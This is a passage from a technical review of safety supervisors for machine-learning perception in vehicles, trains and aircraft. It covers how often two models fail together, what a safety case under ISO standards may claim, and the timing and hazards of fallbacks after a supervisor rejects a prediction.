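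Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, likewise call neighbour searches impractical for most image tasks. Their system, SPROUT, combines up to nine measures of uncertainty, including the main model's confidence and its agreement with other classifiers. A separate classifier learns from past errors how to use these measures to accept or reject a prediction. The benchmark covers 35 datasets, including four of images, which show flowers, food, faces, and everyday objects and animals.

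In the image tests, each of six neural networks served in turn as the main model while the other five checked it. The researchers trained the final decision on three image collections and tested it on the fourth. In the best case they describe in detail, AlexNet misclassified 16.7% of the food images, and after rejection the accepted errors made up 3.3% of all images. SPROUT caught almost every error on the general-purpose collection but brought only a small improvement on flowers and faces.

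Agreement with the other five networks was by far the most important measure, contributing 48% to the final decision. The main model's highest class probability came second with 18%. This supports the idea that a second answer is better evidence than the main model's confidence. But five deep networks are not a simple surrogate, and they made classification take about five times as long. The main model, AlexNet, dates from 2012, before any of the networks that checked it, so stronger models were supervising a weaker one, which is the opposite of what happens in a vehicle.

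The second models could be much simpler for tables of measurements, such as network traffic records. The most important measure there was agreement among decision trees, each trained on a different part of the data. In one test, the main model was wrong on 22.63% of cases, and the monitor rejected 22.64%, including all the errors. That is close to perfect, but the main model was logistic regression, a simple method. Boosted decision trees, which were one of the checkers, usually outperform it on such data.

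The manuscript defines one of the measures incorrectly. The measure is supposed to be 1 if a confident checker agrees with the main model, −1 if a confident checker disagrees, and 0 if the checker is completely uncertain. The printed formula uses the checker's entropy, which is 0 whenever the checker is certain, so it would give the same result for confident agreement and confident disagreement. The measure performed well in the tests, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the software.

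The camera–lidar monitor is the closest of these to a supervisor for a car, because it compares lists of objects. Aslam and colleagues calculate a region of interest around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle and braking ability, and ignore everything outside it. Inside the region, two objects match if their class, distance, width and height are similar enough. An unmatched object in either list counts as an inconsistency.

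Both lists come from YOLO Nano, a small neural-network detector, so the second system is a redundant network rather than an analysable surrogate. The researchers tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. In the first two tests, only the lidar detected a wooden figure. The monitor correctly ignored the figure when it stood outside the region and reported an inconsistency when it stood inside. In the third test, both sensors detected a traffic light and the monitor reported a match. These tests show that the comparison works as intended, but three still scenes can't be used to estimate an acceptance rate or a residual error rate.

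The matching rule also ignores whether an object is to the left or right, and it lets one object match several in the other list. If two pedestrians of similar size stand at the same distance on opposite sides of the lane and the camera system misses one, the other can match both lidar objects, and the monitor reports no problem. Using sideways position and allowing each object only one match would prevent this. A second weakness is harder to fix. The camera detector doesn't measure distance, and the researchers seem to have taken the distances for both lists from the same lidar. If the lidar measured a distance wrongly, both lists would contain the same error and would still match.

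## Errors that both models make

A supervisor works by comparing two answers, so an error passes whenever both models are wrong in the same way. For a single frame,

P(undetected error) = P(main model wrong) × P(surrogate wrong in the same way, given that the main model is wrong)

The last factor is the surrogate's error rate on the frames where the main model is wrong, which can differ from its overall error rate. The two rates were equal in the million-frame example only because it assumed independent errors, so the surrogate was wrong on 3% of the main model's 2,000 errors and 60 passed. The right-hand column below changes only the last factor, raising it to 30%, while the surrogate still makes 30,000 errors in total.

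| | Independent errors | 30% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 1,940 | 1,400 |
| Shared errors accepted | 60 | 600 |
| False rejections | 29,940 | 29,400 |
| Acceptance rate | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Residual error rate | 0.006% | 0.062% |

When the two models' errors overlap in this way, supervision reduces the main model's 0.2% error rate about 3-fold instead of 32-fold. An operator would have trouble noticing this on the road, because the acceptance rate and the number of false rejections hardly change. Even with full labels, the overlap could look harmless, because the correlation between the two models' errors is only 0.07.

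A more accurate surrogate doesn't necessarily catch more errors. If developers halve its own errors to 15,000 by removing false alarms on clear roads, they reduce unnecessary braking, but the same 600 errors still go undetected.

### Why the errors coincide

Both models can make the same error because they share equipment. If they use the same camera, glare or a dirty lens can hide a pedestrian from both. Separate models can also depend on the same processing of sensor data. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, mention an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, in which an Airbus A330 used a poor algorithm, with no diverse backup, to remove spikes from its angle-of-attack data. They point out that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when the rest of a system exists in two different versions.

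Faulty labels are a less obvious cause of shared errors. Suppose the people who draw boxes around pedestrians routinely leave out anyone sitting on the ground. A main model and a surrogate that both learn from these labels will tend to ignore such people. The same annotators usually label the test images, so the test counts the omission as correct and doesn't reveal the shared error. A geometric lidar rule avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from labels. The problem is worst for an imitation surrogate, which learns to reproduce the main model's outputs, including its errors.

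Two models can also fail together because some scenes are hard for almost any model. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics of this for conventional software, using a function they called the intensity of coincident errors to describe how likely programs are to fail together. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the programmers worked independently.

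The table splits the million frames into two kinds of scene. Within each kind, the errors of the two models are completely independent.

| | Frames | Main model errors | Surrogate errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain at night | 20,000 | 1,600 (8%) | 7,400 (37%) | 592 |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 400 (0.04%) | 22,600 (2.3%) | 9 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 601 |

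The overlap is back at 30%, although neither model influenced the other. All it takes is that both do worse in night rain. Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula for the probability that both fail:

pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the two models' average error rates, and θA and θB are their error rates on each kind of input. The covariance measures whether θA and θB rise and fall together. In the table it is 0.00054, nine times the product of pA and pB.

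The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to choose two models that are not both affected by the same conditions. If the surrogate's error rate in night rain were 3%, the same as its average, the covariance would be zero and only 60 errors would pass. The covariance can even be negative if the scenes that are hard for one model are easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier model to programs developed by different methods and showed that such diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely. A camera network and a lidar rule have this diversity in the dark, which affects only the camera, but not in fog, which makes both worse.

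### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on another million tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

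Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 tests on which two or more failed. There were 1,255 such tests, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed together.

Supervision in a vehicle relies on one pair of models, so a total or average over many pairs is a poor guide to how often that pair will fail together. In the experiment, version 8 failed on 323 tests, or 0.03% of them. Version 20 failed on 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed, even though the two came from different universities. If version 8 had been the main model and version 20 its surrogate, the surrogate would never have given the supervisor a correct answer when the main model was wrong. The supervisor might still have noticed some disagreements,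 because each program had to produce 241 results per test and the experiment counted failures on the same test, not identical wrong results. Other pairs rarely failed together. Version 9 failed on 53 tests and version 22 on 9,656, but only two of those tests were the same.

The shared faults were mostly misunderstandings rather than slips. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student's program left out one of these two cases, which Knight and Leveson attributed to a lack of understanding of geometry. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Experience didn't prevent such faults, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with other programs.

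Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs. The programs in their experiment were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had worked in the field for only a few months. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complaining of inaccurate accounts of their work. The factor of ten doesn't carry over to a perception network, which isn't a short Pascal program. But the experiment does show that separate development is no evidence of independent failure. This may soon matter again for surrogates that engineers write as ordinary code. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to produce many versions of a program with large language models, which have made this much cheaper. Versions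 from one language model could well share that model's errors.

### A channel that may be perfect

Multiplying the error rates of two models is therefore wrong in general. Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which a multiplication is valid, though the second number isn't an error rate. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so it was only required to work on at least 999 of every 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

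Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument then has three steps:

1. The whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. If A works, the reactor shuts down, and a perfect B never fails.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
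3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

This argument still holds when some demands are hard, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails on all the hard ones. An argument based on two error rates does not hold in that case.

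In practice, assessors can only estimate pA and pB, and one mistake can make both estimates wrong. If the engineers misunderstood what the system has to do, A will fail more often than the tests suggest, and a proof about B will be a proof of the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby put all such common causes into a separate probability C, and assume that the system always fails if one of them is present. The bound becomes

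C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

If C is 10⁻⁵, pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², values described as plausible and cautious, the system fails on about 2 in 100,000 demands. Half of this failure rate comes from C and half from the product of pA and pB. Better channels can't remove the half that comes from C. If pA and pB were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the system would still fail on about 1 in 100,000 demands.

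The same reasoning works for a monitor that watches a complex system, an arrangement closer to a supervisor in a car. The common term, now called M₁, then covers failures of anything both parts use, such as a shared sensor. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and others, later extended the approach to a simple channel that is only nearly perfect.

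The bound is not useful for most surrogates in this literature. A trained classifier that is wrong on 3% of frames is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound equals the main model's error rate. Such a surrogate may still catch most errors, but its developers have to show this by measurement. The bound is useful only for surrogates with a proof, like the lidar rule in Perception Simplex. For that rule, pB is the probability of a mistake in the proof, the specification or the code, and the unverified steps after the ground rule increase pB.

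Even a correct proof covers the lidar rule only when the air is clear enough, and fog can vary from one obstacle to the next. Littlewood and Rushby discuss a similar weakness using American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its specification required. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a monitored property and the event it should reveal is a matter of reliability, not perfection.

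Fog can defeat a car's camera and lidar at the same time, so its risk must be added to the risk that both models fail independently. Suppose the main model misses one obstacle in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the lidar rule is imperfect. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁵. If one obstacle in 10,000 appears in spray or fog thick enough to defeat both sensors, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Proving the lidar rule perfect would then remove only about a tenth of the risk, and the rest would depend on whether the car detects the fog and slows down.

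### How much data it takes

Where no proof exists, developers have to estimate the overlap from labelled frames on which the main model was wrong. As with the conformal threshold, collecting 200 such errors takes about 100,000 labelled frames. If the surrogate is also wrong on 6 of the 200, the estimated overlap is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 6.4%. This rules out an overlap of 30% but leaves the number of undetected errors uncertain by a factor of almost six.

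Labelling only the frames on which the two models disagree saves effort, but it can't find errors that the models share. Knight and Leveson describe the same shortcut in conventional software, where advocates of writing a program twice proposed running both versions on huge numbers of tests and treating every result on which they agreed as correct. To find shared errors, developers need labels for a random sample of accepted frames, preferably from a source that neither model uses, such as annotators who can watch the next few seconds of the recording.

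A sample of 5,000 independent accepted frames is enough to test for a bad pair of models. With an overlap of 30%, about one accepted frame in 1,600 is wrong, so finding no errors in the sample would rule this case out with 95% confidence. Confirming the good case, in which one accepted frame in 16,000 is wrong, takes at least ten times as many frames.

Developers can also sample frames from conditions where shared errors are likely. In the table above, 1,000 labelled frames from heavy rain at night would contain about 30 shared errors, while 1,000 random frames would contain fewer than one. To get an overall rate, developers weight the rate for each condition by how often that condition occurs. This is the most efficient method, but it only works for conditions that someone has already identified as hard.

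None of these methods can demonstrate very low rates of shared error. Showing that fewer than one frame in a million contains a shared error takes three million independent frames without one. At ten frames a second, one in a million would still mean an undetected error every 28 hours. Most would last a single frame and do no harm, but such a test still falls far short of a safety target. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would require 1,000 vehicles to drive day and night for about 340 years without a failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in this range, and that the other arguments for the assumption are too weak to take it for granted. Littlewood and Rushby consider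 statistical testing of a single channel feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands.

### Two objections

A surrogate can judge the main model without being good enough to replace it, although some critics of surrogates argue otherwise. It has to be right on the frames where the main model is wrong. In the first version of the example, the surrogate makes 15 times as many errors as the main model and would stop the car every few seconds if used on its own, but it still catches 97% of the main model's errors. A surrogate can also have a much smaller job than the main model, as at Sizewell B, where the simple system can shut down the reactor but lacks the primary system's self-tests and other functions.

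The objection that developers should use the surrogate instead of the main model is stronger when the surrogate has to do the whole task. To check the colour of a traffic light, for example, the surrogate has to recognise the colour, which is all the main model does. If it were as accurate as a large network and simple enough to analyse, developers should use it alone. If it were much less accurate, most of its rejections would be false. Surrogates therefore make most sense where a small part of the task, such as detecting solid obstacles, prevents most of the harm.

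The opposite assumption, that the better system should overrule the simpler one, is also risky. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London flamed out because their tanks were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one in charge had a fault that blocked its commands. A simpler, independent unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the control computers, when working, had more sensor data and could judge the fuel more accurately. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended always letting the simple unit's warning through.

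Supervising one neural network with another can help, so the objection that it gains nothing is not literally true. Suppose the second network is as accurate as the main model, with 2,000 errors in a million frames, and is wrong on half of the main model's errors. It catches 1,000 errors and causes only 1,000 false rejections. Half of all rejections are justified, compared with 6% for the simple surrogate, so the vehicle could act on them much more readily. However, the residual error rate is 0.1%, well above the 0.062% in the bad case for the simple surrogate.

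A second network is probably also a better check than the main model's own confidence, which fits the SPROUT results on agreement between networks. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) tested a supervisor that used only confidence. They trained a network on ten classes of small images, mixed its test images with an equal number from another collection, and counted every prediction on the added images as wrong. Some of the most confident predictions were still wrong, so no confidence threshold would have removed all the errors. The test was somewhat unfair to the network because the other collection also contained animals and vehicles, and labelling one of these correctly still counted as an error.

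A second network can't support a safety argument without measurement. The bound for a possibly perfect channel gives no credit because both networks are certainly imperfect, and nobody can calculate in advance how the covariance of their errors depends on training data, labels and network design. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) report on a seminar of researchers and engineers from the car, rail and aviation industries. The participants considered it an open question whether several machine-learning components of low integrity can together make a system of higher integrity. They also expected that an AI-based monitor would make it even harder to argue that the system is safe. The objection is therefore right about the limits of what developers can prove, but the vehicle can still benefit from a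 second network.

### What a safety case may claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. For electronics and software in cars, it usually follows ISO 26262, which grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. Requirements below A need only ordinary quality management. Developers can lower the level for part of a system by decomposition, in which two redundant elements share one requirement. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements at level B, or one at level D and one under quality management. Each element must be able to fulfil the original requirement alone, and the developers must show that the two are sufficiently independent, meaning that no common cause can disable both and a fault in one cannot spread to the other.

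The split into level D and quality management seems well suited to supervision, and the SMILE project hoped to use it. The surrogate takes level D, and the large network needs only quality management. The surrogate then carries the whole claim, so the split works only for a requirement that the surrogate fulfils completely. A lidar rule might take over "do not hit a stationary obstacle of at least this height" in clear air, but requirements about traffic lights stay with the network at their full level. Two requirements at level B would suit a pair of networks better, but each network would then have to reach level B. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that engineers can currently offer only test results for such components, because there is no established framework for arguing from the development process, as engineers would for ordinary software.

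Independence is also harder to show for learned models than for conventional software. Engineers traditionally look for shared power supplies, processors, sensors and code. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a working group from the aviation, rail and car industries, emphasises that a learned component's behaviour is determined more by data than by instructions. Engineers looking for common causes therefore also have to check the training images, the labelling instructions and any network that both models started from. The seminar participants warned against claiming diversity without proof that the components are dissimilar enough.

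ISO 26262 also deals mainly with faults, but a network that misses a pedestrian in fog may be working as built. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such weaknesses. As the seminar participants noted, it gives no guidance on how much residual risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses when the need is too urgent to wait for a full standard.

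For industry in general, the main document is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024). It treats AI inside a safety function separately from a safety function without AI that protects AI-controlled equipment. A neural-network surrogate belongs to the first case and an analysable surrogate to the second. Because a technical report contains no requirements, a developer can use it as guidance but can't claim to comply with it.

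Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to change that. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for both cases, including their architectures. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* in the Serbian standards catalogue. Until the requirements are final, a developer who relies on a surrogate has to justify it under existing safety standards.

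Aviation has gone further in giving credit for a simple monitor. Littlewood and Rushby cite guidelines under which a function at Level A, the highest level of assurance, can consist of a Level C operating channel and a Level A monitor. They add that the monitor alone causes false alarms, so if a false alarm is dangerous, the monitor needs much stronger evidence against false alarms than against missed errors. The same applies to cars. In one of their examples, a 1-in-1,000 chance of imperfection is low enough for missed errors, but the chance must be one in a million for false alarms with serious consequences.

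Railways have long compared the results of two programs in systems where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish State Railways signalling system around Gothenburg that ran two separately written programs and switched the signals to red whenever their results differed. The Airbus A310 similarly compared two programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if a large enough difference lasted longer than a set time. Both designs respond to disagreement, so neither protects against the two programs making the same mistake.

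In a safety case for a car with a lidar surrogate, developers could claim that the surrogate alone meets a stated requirement under stated conditions, and that the car detects when those conditions no longer hold. They could also give a measured upper limit on the errors that both models make, for the conditions in which they measured it. They could not multiply the two models' error rates and present the product as the vehicle's error rate.

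## What the vehicle does after a rejection

After a rejection, the vehicle is still moving and needs something other than the main model's prediction to act on. Its options, or fallbacks, range from using the surrogate's prediction to stopping completely. The table lists them roughly from least to most disruptive.

| Fallback | What it needs | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Use the surrogate's output | A surrogate that reports enough to plan with | Braking for an obstacle that isn't there |
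| Hold the last accepted state | A recent accepted prediction | New obstacles are missing |
| Ask a second model | Computing time | The second model may be wrong too |
| Slow down | An early warning | Faster traffic behind |
| Hand over to a person | Several seconds and an attentive person | A late or wrong reaction |
| Brake to a stop | Stopping distance and a safe place to stop | A rear-end collision, or a stationary car in a live lane |

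### From the frame to the brakes

The supervisor and the fallback have to finish their work while braking can still prevent a collision. For a stationary obstacle at distance D, a car with speed v and deceleration a has this much time before it must start to brake:

t = (D − v²/(2a)) / v

This is the safe-speed formula for the lidar surrogate, solved for time. In the earlier city example, a car at 50 km/h had an obstacle 22 metres ahead and could brake at 7 m/s², which gives 0.59 seconds. The delays between the obstacle's appearance and the start of braking must add up to no more than that.

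| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next lidar scan | 100 ms |
| Detecting obstacles and comparing the lists | 48 ms |
| Waiting for two more scans to confirm the disagreement | 200 ms |
| Sending the command to the brakes | 10 ms |
| Building up brake pressure | 200 ms |
| Total | 558 ms |

The first two figures are the scan interval and computing times used earlier for Perception Simplex. The third follows from a rule that requires three disagreements in a row, and the last two are assumptions. The total leaves about 34 milliseconds, during which the car travels half a metre.

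If the car also spent 100 milliseconds consulting a second model, it would hit the obstacle at about 13 km/h. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 m/s², braking alone takes 24 metres, so even an instant decision would come too late. A car therefore has to pick one fallback that fits the remaining time instead of trying them one after another, and if little time is left, it has to brake.

Some steps can overlap. If the car starts building brake pressure after the first disagreement, while the supervisor waits for two more scans, the total time falls to 358 milliseconds. If the disagreement then disappears, the car releases the pressure with little effect.

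### Fallbacks that keep the car moving

The planner can use the surrogate's output immediately because the surrogate has already computed it. The planner should add the surrogate's obstacles to the main model's list, keeping everything already on it. Suppose the lidar surrogate reports an obstacle that the main camera network doesn't, but misses a cyclist that the network detected. If the car switched entirely to the lidar list, a disagreement about the other obstacle would remove the cyclist from the planner's input. A combined list keeps the cyclist, but a false alarm from either system is then enough to make the car brake. A list of occupied squares also doesn't give the planner enough information to steer around a moving obstacle.

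During a short gap in accepted predictions, the vehicle can hold the last accepted state and move each object forward at its last known speed. These positions quickly become inaccurate. If the car ahead starts to brake at 7 m/s² just after the last accepted frame, it will be 0.9 metres closer than predicted after half a second and 14 metres closer after two seconds. Holding the last state also doesn't help if the supervisor rejected a prediction because an obstacle was missing, since the last accepted state probably lacks it too. Holding works better for things that change slowly, such as lane lines.

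In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues tested passing rejected cases to other models. They built a chain of three small networks that classify German traffic signs. A gate in front of each network estimates the probability that the network will classify the image correctly. The gates are reliability models, since they don't classify the sign. If the estimate is above 0.9, the network classifies the image. Otherwise the image goes to the next network, which the researchers trained on images that the earlier gates had rejected. If no gate's estimate is above 0.9, the system rejects the image and can trigger a safety measure, such as driving more slowly.

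On 12,630 test images, the first network alone was right 62.5% of the time and wrong 37.5% of the time. The whole chain was right on 64.1%, wrong on 7.9% and rejected 28.0%. The published counts show how each stage contributed:

| | Images | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by network 1 | 7,358 | 9.5% |
| Answered by network 2 | 1,309 | 12.3% |
| Answered by network 3 | 430 | 33.0% |
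| Rejected | 3,533 | – |

Most of the reduction in errors comes from the first gate. If the system had discarded every case that gate rejected, its residual error rate would have been 9.5%. Passing those cases to the two extra networks raised the acceptance rate from 58% to 72%, but it also raised the residual error rate to 11.0%. The networks were tiny, and an accuracy of 62.5% is very low for this collection of signs. The gates were larger than the networks they supervised, so the results may not apply to a simple gate in front of a large main model.

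Slowing down gives the car more time for all the other steps. At 40 km/h, the car in the worked case has 1.19 seconds before it must brake, twice as long as at 50 km/h. A false rejection does little harm, because the car can speed up again. But slowing by 10 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, so this fallback suits gradual problems, such as thickening fog, better than an obstacle that suddenly appears on one list.

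### Handing over and stopping

Handing over to a person also works only for gradual problems. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, a car at 108 km/h travels 150 metres, twice the distance at which the Waymo lidar could detect a half-metre obstacle. During those seconds the car has to drive itself using perception that the supervisor has just rejected, so a handover needs another fallback to cover the wait. In both the Tempe and Philadelphia crashes, the person supposed to be watching the road was probably looking at something else.

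Hard braking protects against an obstacle in front but can cause a collision behind. Suppose two cars travel at 108 km/h, 30 metres apart, and the front one brakes at 7 m/s² for an obstacle that doesn't exist. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and also brakes at 7 m/s², but still hits the front car with a speed difference of 38 km/h. If the front car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the driver behind responds as before, the gap shrinks by about 6 metres and the cars don't collide. But gentle braking takes 150 metres to stop the car, compared with 64 metres for hard braking, so the surrogate has to detect a real obstacle much earlier.

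A stopped car can be in danger, for example in a tunnel or on a level crossing. The hard shoulder is usually safer than a traffic lane, but to reach it the car has to find the lane lines and check that the next lane is free. It may not be able to do either if its perception has just failed.

### Trains and aircraft

Stopping creates fewer new hazards for a train, because signalling normally keeps the next train at a safe distance. However, a freight train that slows at 0.5 m/s² needs about 770 metres to stop from 100 km/h. With a sensor range of 100 metres, it could stop in time only from speeds below 36 km/h, even if it braked without delay.

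Stopping is usually safe on a railway, so a supervisor there can follow a simple rule. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes two independent detection channels for driverless freight trains. A voter signals an obstacle as soon as either channel reports one, and if both do, it uses the shorter distance. This produces more false alarms, at nearly the sum of the two channels' rates, but on a railway these mostly cause delays.

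Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from the available performance data that a single machine-learning channel can't meet the requirements of safety integrity level 3, the second-highest of four levels. They also suggest using two differently trained neural networks as the two channels, but this option is weaker because different training alone doesn't make the networks fail independently.

An aircraft on approach can't stop, so its fallback is a go-around, in which it adds power, climbs and tries again. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second on the usual 3-degree descent is about 16 seconds from touchdown when it is 60 metres above the runway. At that height, a supervisor can wait for many more frames than one in a city car can. Lower down, a go-around is riskier because the aircraft keeps sinking for a moment after thrust starts to increase.

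Go-arounds also use fuel and disrupt other traffic, so an aircraft can't make one for every rejected image. The combined monitors in the landing study discussed earlier rejected 41% of the images. At that rate, the aircraft would need something else to rely on between accepted images, such as its instrument landing system or the last accepted position.

### Acting on the worst plausible state

Rejecting a prediction discards useful information, since even a poor estimate narrows down where an obstacle can be. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, keep the main model's estimate and make it more cautious. Their method is based on a perception contract, which assigns to each true state x of the vehicle a set M(x) of possible outputs. The contract has to meet two conditions:

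- Conformance: in state x, the main model's output always lies in M(x), whatever the weather.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever output in M(x) its controller receives.

The sets that Hsieh and colleagues computed for a lane-keeping car are a contract of this kind. Because a car on the road doesn't know its true state, Miao and colleagues reverse the contract. For an output y, they define the preimage

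M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

which contains every true state in which the main model could have produced y. For example, if the network reports a vehicle 20 metres ahead, the preimage might contain all distances from 14 to 23 metres. The car then acts as if the riskiest of these were true, which is 14 metres.

This provably keeps the car safe under certain assumptions. If the contract conforms, the true state is in the preimage, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The proof also assumes that any action safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. That is reasonable for braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for an obstacle at 14 metres will also stop for one at 20. It is doubtful for steering, because if the preimage contains positions on both sides of the lane, a correction that keeps a car near the left edge in its lane could push a car near the right edge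 out of it.

The researchers learned the preimage from data. They recorded about 5,000 pairs of true states and main-model outputs in three hours of simulated driving and used most of them to train a Bayesian neural network. Its weights are random variables, so repeated runs on the same input give different answers, which together form the preimage.

They tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. With the true state from the simulator, the car was safe in all 54. With the main model alone, it was safe in 9, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made the car safe in 33 of those 45 and kept it safe in the original 9. In those 33, the added caution made the drive only 2.8% longer on average than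 with perfect perception.

The nine safe scenarios were exactly those with clear weather. The researchers chose extreme conditions for the rest, so the result doesn't show how often the main model would fail in ordinary driving.

In the 12 scenarios that the correction didn't recover, the logged true state was sometimes outside the learned set. For example, if the set runs from 14 to 23 metres but the vehicle ahead is 11 metres away, the car doesn't brake hard enough. The set contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data, so the proof's assumption failed in about one case in eleven.

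The controller seems to have mattered too. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with the same steering method, a version of the pure pursuit algorithm, and none with the simplest of the three methods, although all three used the same correction network. That network receives only the main model's estimates of distance, lane position and heading, so it has no direct information about the weather. It produces the same set for an estimate of 20 metres in fog as in sunshine. A reliability model could help by detecting fog and widening the set.

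### When the main model's software fails

The supervisor also has to keep working if the main model's software crashes, responds too late or comes under attack. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a design from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa that uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines. One machine runs the neural network under ordinary Linux. The other, the safe domain, runs the monitor and a simple controller, and only it can operate the motors. Each machine has its own processor cores and memory, so a crash on the Linux side shouldn't stop the monitor.

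In one of two test systems, the monitor also checks whether the network's latest message is new, and switches to the simple controller if it isn't. A supervisor in a car needs the same check. If a perception network froze just after reporting a clear road, that message would stay in memory, and the car would keep acting on it unless the supervisor checked the message's age.

That test system was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright with a new command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the round trip to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest trip met the deadline by about 0.02 milliseconds, and 10,000 cycles are only 40 seconds of operation, so a longer run might well include a trip that misses it.

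The pendulum example also shows how a system can return to normal operation. The monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller can recover. It disconnects the network when the index reaches 1 and reconnects it only after the index falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching. A car needs a similar gap, or it might alternate between braking and accelerating whenever a disagreement comes and goes.

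The other test system was a small rover in a corridor. As the rover neared an obstacle, the safe domain limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe domain triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The safe domain slowed the rover near the walls, and it finished the course. A message round trip between the two domains took 10 microseconds or less in more than 99% of measurements, so isolation uses almost none of the timing budget.

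These tests don't show what happens when the network's domain crashes, because it kept running. The network was a controller, not a perception system, and it received its distances from the safe domain's own lidar software. If that software missed an obstacle, both domains would miss it. The two domains also share a chip, so a hardware fault could disable both. The brakes would then need their own rule for when no command arrives, such as slowing the car.

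### SAFEXPLAIN's safety patterns

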